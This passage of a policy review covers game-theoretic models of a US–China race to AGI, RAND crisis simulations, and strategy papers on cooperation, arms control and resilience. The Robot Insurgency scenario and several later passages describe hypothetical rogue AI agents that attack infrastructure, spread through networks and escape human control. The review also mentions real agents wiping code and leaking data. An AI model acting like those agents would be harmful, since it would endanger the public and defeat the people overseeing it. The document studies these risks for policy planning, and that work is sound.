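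A round in the model is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If a government can hide a project for two years, AGI is more likely to arrive in that time than if inspectors would find the project in a month. Verification reassures each side and shortens the period in which cheating could succeed. It becomes more important as AGI gets closer, when even a brief undetected head start might be decisive.

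### When one country is ahead

The countries in the RAND model are identical, so the model cannot be used to test the argument that the United States should stay ahead in order to be careful. A small extension that is not in the paper can be used to test it. The extension keeps A at 100, B at 20 and c at 10, but assumes that the leader has a 0.90 chance of coming first if both countries are cautious and a 0.95 chance if it alone accelerates. Accelerating is then worth 0.05 × 80 = 4 to the leader, which is less than the cost of 10. The leader therefore holds back, whereas one of two equal countries would race given the same values of A, B and c.

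The result no longer holds once the rival accelerates. Both countries then incur c whether or not the leader accelerates, so even a small improvement in the leader's chances makes acceleration worthwhile. The rival also has more to gain. If accelerating alone would raise its chance of coming first from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain worth 16, it would accelerate and the leader would follow. A lead therefore allows the leader to be cautious only if something else restrains the rival.

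*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning based on a more developed model. In it, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause for safety. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of that. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race, first with evenly matched countries and then with a frontrunner that has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice.

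| How costly catastrophe must be before a country pauses | Evenly matched country | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Pauses at any cost | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think that catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Two evenly matched countries could keep a mutual pause if they trusted each other. If one pulled ahead, it would pause whatever the other did, but the other would race because the leader's pause gave it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Under this assumption, widening the American lead would make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports chip controls as a way to buy time for safety, unless the lead is so large that China could not catch up during the pause.

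In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 16.4, even if each expects the other to race. The RAND model excludes this outcome because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the harm c if either one accelerates, even if the cautious country reaches AGI first. Roussel and colleagues instead make the danger depend on the winner's own safety choice, so a careful country can prevent a catastrophe by winning. If the RAND model made the same assumption, mutual acceleration in the example would stop being an equilibrium once c passed about 53.

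Both assumptions could be wrong. A reckless project that comes second might keep going and cause a disaster, a possibility Roussel and colleagues list among the limits of their model. But a careful winner might be able to stop it.

Two of their seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. The affiliation is relevant to their further claim that the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, though it does not affect the algebra. They base this claim on expert letters, polls of Americans and the creation of government safety institutes. The laggard has the highest threshold in their model, and this evidence reveals little about how Beijing judges the danger.

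### Sabotage, wonder weapons and preemption

In a second set of models published by RAND, countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he includes cumulative risks, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems.

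In both RAND studies, the belief that AGI brings a decisive military advantage encourages racing, while a catastrophe that threatens both countries gives them a reason to stop and could make the game cooperative. But for Root, the cooperation would support nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from spreading. This is a narrower goal than slowing down, because Washington and Beijing could agree to keep powerful models away from terrorists and still race against each other.

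Repeated interaction can sustain caution in the first study but worsens competition in Root's. Game theory allows for both results, because countries that face each other repeatedly can punish a rival for cheating, but they also have more opportunities to do damage and more reason to weaken an opponent they will meet again. A government therefore cannot assume that a long rivalry will make both sides more cautious.

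The simpler model can include preemption, which Mitre had warned senators about, only as part of c. A rival's motive to attack first grows as the leader gets closer to winning, so a policy aimed at a decisive lead puts the leader at risk just as the policy is about to succeed.

Some strategists have proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each country would deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, with anything from hidden interference in training to physical attacks on data centers. A RAND researcher rejects the idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could make the threat credible without nuclear weapons. This does not contradict Root, because sabotage that only delays a rival can be worth attempting even if it is too weak to deter the rival from continuing.

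Better security would change the kind of sabotage that countries use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, deterrence by sabotage would depend on the threat of missiles. Reaching RAND's highest security level would protect a country much better against theft, but it might leave a frightened rival with only violent options.

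### The argument that racing defeats itself

Several philosophers and AI policy researchers have argued that a race to AGI would be a mistake even for the country most likely to win. Their argument matters here because it rests on national self-interest, so a government could accept it without putting humanity ahead of its own country.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises that supporters of a race rely on: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a government would have to get past three dangers to win.

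The first danger is war. If superintelligence would let the United States defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to attack American data centers before the project is finished. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to beat it. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but something that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time left for safety.

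Loss of control is another risk. An advantage is decisive only if the rival cannot catch up, so the new system would have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers the least time to adapt their methods for controlling it. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system that could defeat any army.

The last danger comes from winning the race. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming power over American courts, Congress and the army as over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race meant to protect liberal democracy could end it in the United States. In the RAND model, this danger reduces A, the value of winning, as well as increasing the risk. A great enough prize might give a government reason to accept a very large c, but that reason disappears if the prize itself is in doubt.

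They infer that the race is a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, but the text makes clear that they intended the payoffs given here.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they claim that verification can work even if it is far from perfect. In the RAND example with c at 25, a country needed 64% confidence, so the confidence required depends a good deal on whether a race is merely harmful or disastrous.

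This approach persuades only people who accept its premises. Mitre suggested to senators that AGI might instead shift power gradually, to the country that adopted it best. A rival would then have less reason to start a war, and there would be more time to improve control methods. Even so, a government might reasonably want to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but say that a country can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is not an objection to chip controls as such.

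Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premise. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think is how supporters of racing see the situation, and revise its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers indicate only the order of preference.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
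| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects the many ways a race could end in disaster, including several that technical research cannot prevent. For example, a tyrant could use a perfectly obedient AGI. A race also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that find a model dangerous are also useful only if the developer is able to stop.

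The second revision reflects doubts that the winner could dominate. A country with a slight lead may not be able to defeat its rival, and theft or sabotage could prevent the lead from growing. If explosive progress did create a large lead, it would also increase the risk that nobody controlled the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after these two revisions, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. Racing still does as well as holding back against a restrained rival, and better against one that races, so a cautious government would have no reason to avoid it. The conclusion depends on the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety research, prevent misuse and reduce tension. Those benefits are plausible, but anyone who doubts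 that the United States and China can cooperate will not accept a payoff that already includes them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made their argument stronger at an earlier stage. They subtract the risks of racing only when both countries race, although an American AGI could escape control even if China had held back. Abraham and colleagues also subtract those risks when a country races alone. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did the same, holding back would become the better choice against a rival that also holds back, without any assumption about the benefits of cooperation.

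The sharpest disagreement comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which the loser of the race gets almost nothing. A country that expects ruin if it loses will take even a small chance of controlling AGI, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. Greater danger can also widen the range of conditions in which racing is rational. In the RAND model, by contrast, the loser still has B and therefore something to protect. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first, and that verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the end, when one side might suddenly break out.

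How bad it would be to come second therefore matters as much as how dangerous AGI would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that experts disagree about how bad coming second would be. Some worry that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in a 2025 RAND volume, argues that countermeasures could prevent this. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons would keep its deterrent after losing the race, and would have much less reason to gamble on winning it. Even then, leaders who feared losing their deterrent might attack in a crisis.

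All these models also leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. RAND's answer is to accelerate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to give one, because they think no rival is certain to race and American racing would make China more likely to do so. They argued in 2025 that no real race had started, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had public weights. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In a coordination game, a mistake about this could do great harm, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to accelerate will start the race itself.

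## Simulated crises and what participants chose

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate meetings of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. The players must recommend a US response to an emergency involving advanced AI. They can argue about what each government should believe about its rival, whereas the mathematical models of a race to AGI take those beliefs as given.

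### How an exercise runs

Between 10 and 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss their aims and options. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first recommendations in light of what they have learned. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

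In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that RAND chose this method because they expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. The exercises are therefore meant to identify the judgments that decisions depend on, the capabilities officials would want and the plans they would need. Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers running the program, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

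According to Girven, by autumn 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND now counts hundreds of sessions. Some look beyond the government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five of these to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks.

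A notetaker records each discussion, and RAND analysts later review the notes for the issues on which decisions seemed to depend, including needs that the players only implied. Smith and colleagues often report how many groups raised a point, but they give no votes or counts of individual opinions. Even when all four groups wanted something, readers can't tell whether most people in each group did.

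### From a cyberattack to a choice about Beijing

The Robot Insurgency scenario puts the two concerns in direct conflict. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues pool the results, so the account below combines the four groups.

The meeting opens after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to consider whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems at home.

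All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, including whether it was China. The answer changed what they wanted from Beijing.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
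| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to work closely with it against a rogue AI. Misjudging who was responsible could be disastrous. If the United States blamed China for something an AI system had done, it might start a war and lose the partner it most needed. If it blamed an AI system for a Chinese attack, it might show China how its defenses worked.

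The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. A government could therefore feel the most pressure to act against China, rather than wait for better evidence, when it knew least about whether China was responsible.

The groups looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures resemble shared recommendations because a government would want them against either a hostile state or an uncontrolled AI system, but they leave open what to say to the Chinese government.

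In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, and they wanted the two governments to have set it up and learned about the threat beforehand. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might be unable to rely on ordinary communications.

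The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. The United States would then be asking China for help while warning it not to attack. Governments can do both, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 when they set up a hotline while maintaining nuclear deterrence. But if the United States deployed forces as a warning, China might suspect that the request for help was a trick.

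The players also wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, but they did not know what would work. In every group, at least some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the agents' attack because they expected to need AI to defend against it.

The exercise ends with advice to the president, so the players could favor contacting Beijing without having to win its agreement. In a real crisis, Chinese officials might suspect that the agents were an American weapon, or refuse to let foreigners examine infected Chinese networks. The recommendation shows that the players saw the need for cooperation, but it is weak evidence that the two countries would cooperate.

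### What the government could not see or do

The players thought the government lacked much of what it would need. They wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and to capture and study copies of the agent. But most AI experts work for private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the agent's activity. Members of Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 2026, when they had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its models' break-ins.

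Shutting down dangerous machines was also difficult. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable and had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. They doubted that the government could shut machines down on a wide scale, so they wanted to know whether it could shut down only the riskiest ones. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Two groups discussed building shutdown switches into machines but raised concerns about security and civil rights. The players also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

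Some participants thought ordinary people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

European officials faced similar gaps in a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of its risks.

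The officials' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, so acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Concern about national competitiveness can therefore slow the response to a dangerous system even when the attackers are criminals. In the second turn, someone released an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had held over the first developer. The officials also debated whether to share threat information only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

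### When AGI itself is the prize

In Robot Insurgency, players learn from the second briefing that a rogue AI is their most urgent problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, in which players are not told which problem is most urgent. First, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

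The participants' disagreements about what to do closely followed the two framings. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater danger than AI's threat to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it, which Predd and colleagues call an "entente".

Participants who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They also more seriously considered options that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China, which is the same trade-off as in the race models.

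It is less clear which belief came first. Someone who already distrusted China might have decided that AGI must bring a lasting advantage because that belief supported the tough response they preferred. Researchers could check by asking participants about China and AGI before and after the briefing.

The participants knew they lacked important facts, including whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly and to assess whether any advantage would last. Yet many of their proposals for helping American companies did not depend on the answers, so a company that was wrong about having AGI would still have gained a great deal from claiming it. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give AI laboratories sensitive or even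 classified data.

The conflict took another form in the Viral Uplift scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Restricting models could slow scientific and commercial progress, while concentrating on likely misusers depends on knowing whom to watch. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a virus from any source and would not require the United States to slow its AI development.

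### Putting a player on the other side

In the Day After exercises, the scenario's designers script all of China's actions. *Breakwater* (2026) is instead a two-player simulation of rival AI powers, so each side faces an opponent who makes their own choices. It examines how beliefs about the arrival of AGI affect the risks players take.

In the mathematical models, expecting AGI soon can make restraint harder or easier to sustain, depending on the payoffs. A person who expects AGI in ten years might also take a dangerous step out of fear, because the opponent seems to expect it next year.

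One such step is an attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out factors that could make a state more or less likely to attack, either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. The danger depends on how two governments interpret each other, so it is difficult to study in an exercise where participants play only one of them.

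### What the exercises can and cannot establish

The main strength of the exercises is that they show which facts would change a participant's mind. Someone can support both tougher competition with China and better preparation for rogue AI for years without noticing a conflict, but the conflict is hard to miss when that person has to respond to an attack of unknown origin. All four Robot Insurgency groups asked who was responsible, which is also encouraging because the groups were very different. One consisted of 11 current or former government officials, while another had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

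But the participants were not representative of government. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, only 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND first looked for officials in offices that worked on AI policy or had responsibilities AGI might affect. It then added people whom invitees or its own experts recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably leaves out many officials who think AGI is a distraction and who would also take part in decisions during a real crisis.

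The scenario strongly affects the result. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasized loss of control, and their second briefing establishes that AI agents are responsible, whereas real intelligence agencies might disagree about this for months. In the scenario, the agents have also already spread around the world, so the participants' view that an effective response might be nearly impossible follows largely from the premise. The groups in Robot Insurgency agreed on the need to cooperate with China. Participants in Two Moonshots were divided, most likely because its scenario has the two countries racing each other rather than facing a common enemy.

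RAND also set no budget when it asked participants what capabilities they would want, so nobody had to choose between backup power systems and a team of AI investigators. People who have just faced an imaginary disaster will naturally want many capabilities. Their lists are therefore useful for finding gaps but poor guides to priorities.

Role-play leaves out other pressures. A real secretary of defense has to protect a department and persuade a president, and could lose the job over a bad decision. A player who recommends sharing secrets with Beijing risks very little. The exercises may therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be. Because nobody dies in them, they may also make military action look easier than it would be.

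RAND has so far used the exercises mainly to discover questions, and it made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions. Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups might be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those groups with others that could not would be closer to an experiment, and could show whether better evidence changes what people recommend or whether those who most distrust China would still want to act against it.

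## RAND's strategy papers on racing, cooperation and resilience

RAND authors disagree about whether the United States should try to outrun China or reach an agreement with it, a question that participants in Two Moonshots had two hours to decide. They also disagree about how much Washington and Beijing could cooperate. Some doubt that the two countries are in a race to AGI, at least in the sense of a sprint with a winner.

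### Reasons to fight, compete or cooperate

In an August 2025 paper, Michael Chase and William Marcellino asked whether each of the five national security problems that Mitre had described to the Senate gave the United States and China reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. According to RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter from the same month, conflict could become more likely if either country achieved AGI, but AGI could also give both new reasons to reduce risks together. Chase and Marcellino conclude that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes.

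The table below applies their question to each problem and adds the main obstacle to an agreement.

| Problem | Reason to fight or compete | Reason to cooperate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Each fears that the other will get one first | Both would be safer if neither had one | Neither can be sure that the other has stopped |
| Systemic shift in power | The country that adapts better gains on the other | Few reasons, beyond keeping the change peaceful | One country's relative gain is the other's loss |
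| Nonexperts with dangerous weapons | A government might ignore groups that threaten only its rival | A pathogen or malware could reach both countries | Details of dangerous abilities can help an attacker |
| AI as an independent power | Precautions cost time | An escaped system could spread through both countries' networks | A government that loses control may want to hide it |
| Instability | Fear of the other's success could prompt an attack | Neither wants an accidental war | Each may take reassurance for a trick |

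The prospects for US–China cooperation are best for misuse by nonexperts and loss of control, because neither government gains much if these harm the other country. The prospects are worst for a shift in power, because if AGI makes one country's army more effective, the other becomes weaker by comparison, even when diplomatic relations are good.

Chase and Marcellino do not expect cooperation to happen without effort. RAND quotes their call for "deliberate and carefully calibrated" diplomacy, which they hope would prevent misunderstandings that could lead to an unwanted war. Such diplomacy is hard to time. Talks do the most good before a crisis, as the players in Robot Insurgency recognized, but each government can also most easily believe then that it will win and need no agreement. Showing that both sides would benefit does not solve this, since two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would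 also both benefit from restraint, yet each has an incentive to defect.

### What the two countries could safely share

Even cooperation on safety can help a rival build better AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired designs that made AI systems more efficient but not safer. Chinese developers who are short of chips would find such designs especially useful. Preserving the American lead is therefore a reason to refuse some cooperation that people worried about accidents would welcome.

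Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at RAND, looked for research topics that avoid this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They judged that research on verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable, neither of which requires a country to give away better training methods.

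A government can also prepare now for possible cooperation later. *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) starts from the premise that keeping the option of later engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort to preserve it. (Assurance means providing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.) An official who distrusts Beijing could accept this more easily than a treaty, because preparing for talks concedes little. If an AI accident then frightened both governments, they would already have some groundwork for cooperating.

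But options can disappear over time. For example, the United States will be able to get fewer concessions from China in exchange for American chips as Huawei's output grows. Successive administrations can also keep preparing instead of deciding, each describing cooperation as something for the next one to consider.

### Arms control and the AI cartel

Formal arms control would require more trust than any of this. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on the subject for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the volume's editors, the contributors broadly agreed that traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI.

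Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why arms control is difficult for AI by comparing it with nuclear technology. A nuclear program needs unusual facilities that inspectors can visit without learning much about the rest of the economy. Civilian and military AI, however, are often functionally identical. Inspectors would need to see a great deal of a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart reliably, and could not detect cheating with less access. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

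They would therefore make military AI easier to recognize instead of trying to control AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to enforce common standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. These standards could include verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, and because they could lose access to lucrative markets if they stayed out.

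The plan's weakness is that a general-purpose model can do military work without military hardware or a watermark, so an army could hide its use of AI by running a commercial product. The cartel would also reduce the risk of losing control only through whatever safety protocols its members adopted, because civilian systems can escape human control too. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about checking computing projects directly.

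### A marathon of adoption

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. People in national security tend to imagine a sprint that will end within a few years, when the first country introduces AGI. Ding doubts this premise, which makes an AGI treaty seem urgent. He expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, and he devotes most of the paper to a national strategy for it.

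Ding had made the historical case for this view in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argued that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained enough engineers to use new machinery across many industries, and that inventing the machinery first mattered less.

Ding's strategy, which treats competition with China as a marathon, has mixed effects on catastrophic risk. If the competition will last for decades, a developer loses little by testing a model for another three months, so the competition is a poor reason to rush. But a government that wants rapid adoption has more reason to resist rules on how people use AI. Wide adoption also gives more people access to powerful systems and puts those systems into more critical infrastructure.

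His argument would be much weaker if AGI could manage its own adoption. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to rebuild them and workers had to learn new methods. An AI system that could write a company's software, redesign its procedures and train its staff might make a similar change in a few years. New buildings, laws and supply chains would still take time, but a slow adopter might have much less time to catch up than in the past.

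### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, and Mitre also thought it too simple to describe the competition with China as a single race. In "The Real AI Race" (*Foreign Affairs*, July 2025), they divided it into five. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) calls the five races a pentathlon. He lists the races to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem, and to apply AI to military and intelligence work. The fifth is the effort to avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

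A policy that helps the United States in one race can hurt it in another. For example, strict chip controls may slow China's progress toward AGI but may also push foreign customers toward Huawei, which would weaken America's position in the global ecosystem. Four months after Mitre told senators that the United States should stay at the forefront of AI, he and Kahl argued that the country would need more than innovation to compete.

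Avoiding a catastrophe fits the metaphor badly because both countries can do it, whereas only one can be first to AGI, and an accident in either could harm both. Describing safety as part of the race may help win funding for it from officials mainly interested in China. But it may also encourage them to think that success elsewhere can offset a poor result in safety, as an athlete can make up for a bad long jump, when a larger share of the world's AI market would do little to offset the harm from an engineered pandemic.

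### Risk management as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that even a country that cared only about outperforming its rivals would have reason to be careful with AI. He expects frequent AI accidents that fall well short of a catastrophe but add up to serious losses. In earlier work, he and David Frelinger described plausible AI incidents that could cost from millions to billions of dollars.

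He bases this expectation on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and have little slack between them. Operators cannot foresee every combination of failures, and one failure causes the next before anybody understands the first. Jackson points out that companies are now adding fast and sometimes unpredictable AI agents to systems that already fit this description. Agents have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a 2026 survey of companies using AI, only one in five reported having mature governance for autonomous agents.

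If such accidents are inevitable, the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the damage matter more than the total benefits. In a hypothetical example, one country adopts advanced AI two years before another, and each gains 100 a year from it. The first loses 30 a year to accidents and the second loses 20. The second country's cumulative net gain catches up 16 years after the first country's start. If both countries' accident losses double, it catches up in six years. Jackson similarly concludes that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe, more systemic and more likely to spread.

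This is a stronger argument than Matheny's 2023 claim to the House Science Committee that safer products would win consumers' trust, because in Jackson's account, a careful country keeps more of its gains even if no customer notices its precautions. But a company can still save money by skipping precautions while others bear most of the damage, so precautions that benefit a country may not benefit each of its companies. Jackson does not leave the job to AI developers. He draws on civil defense and on preparations for terrorism after September 11, 2001, to discuss measures that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government could take.

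The theory works only for the futures Jackson selects, and he concentrates on four scenarios between radical abundance and human extinction. He assumes that AI brings large benefits in all four. A country with a decisive military advantage might not give a slower rival 16 years to catch up, and a country cannot recover from a large enough catastrophe by accumulating smaller gains afterward. Jackson's case for resilience is persuasive for ordinary accidents and moderately large disasters, but it does not show that the same budget would be enough to protect against an AI system nobody could stop.

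### When the danger would be greatest

If AGI matters as much as its developers expect, its arrival could be dangerous even for countries that handle everyday accidents well. The Perry World House contributors disagree about when that danger would peak. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst period would be a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI, when governments could easily misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period and give countries a shared understanding of the risks. AGI itself might then help them make better predictions.

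Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers speed itself a danger. He argues that fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI improves. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks done on a computer, and that it would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

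Kreps's recommendation depends on combining speed with transparency, and Kreps and colleagues' editors question whether competition makes transparency less likely. It probably does, because a government that thinks it is close to winning has good reason to hide how close it is, and a laboratory in a hurry has less time to demonstrate anything to outsiders. The uncertainty might continue even after AGI arrives, because there may be no single test by which both countries could recognize it. Brundage identifies a more direct cause of accidents, but slowing down would not resolve Kreps's concern if the slower race were also more secretive.

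James Fearon is less worried about great-power war. To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a country would need to find and destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons in one attack, and could never test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, keep important systems off computer networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and conduct campaigns that weaken social cohesion. That danger would grow as the technology spread, so it might be greatest well after the first country reached AGI.

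Fearon's argument is weaker as a prediction of what frightened leaders would do. Karl Mueller, the volume's contributor from RAND, points out that even if Fearon is right about the technology, stability depends on what leaders believe.

### Attacks to stop a rival, or to stay ahead of one

A RAND paper on such attacks, which an Argentine military engineering faculty circulated as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, considers how a state might respond if its rival seems about to win the race, and what the winner might do when others challenge its new position. The paper uses past shifts in power and the history of nuclear proliferation to identify what would make leaders more likely to attack. Uncertainty could lead them to attack because they feared the worst, or to hold back because they did not want to start a war over a danger they could not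 measure.

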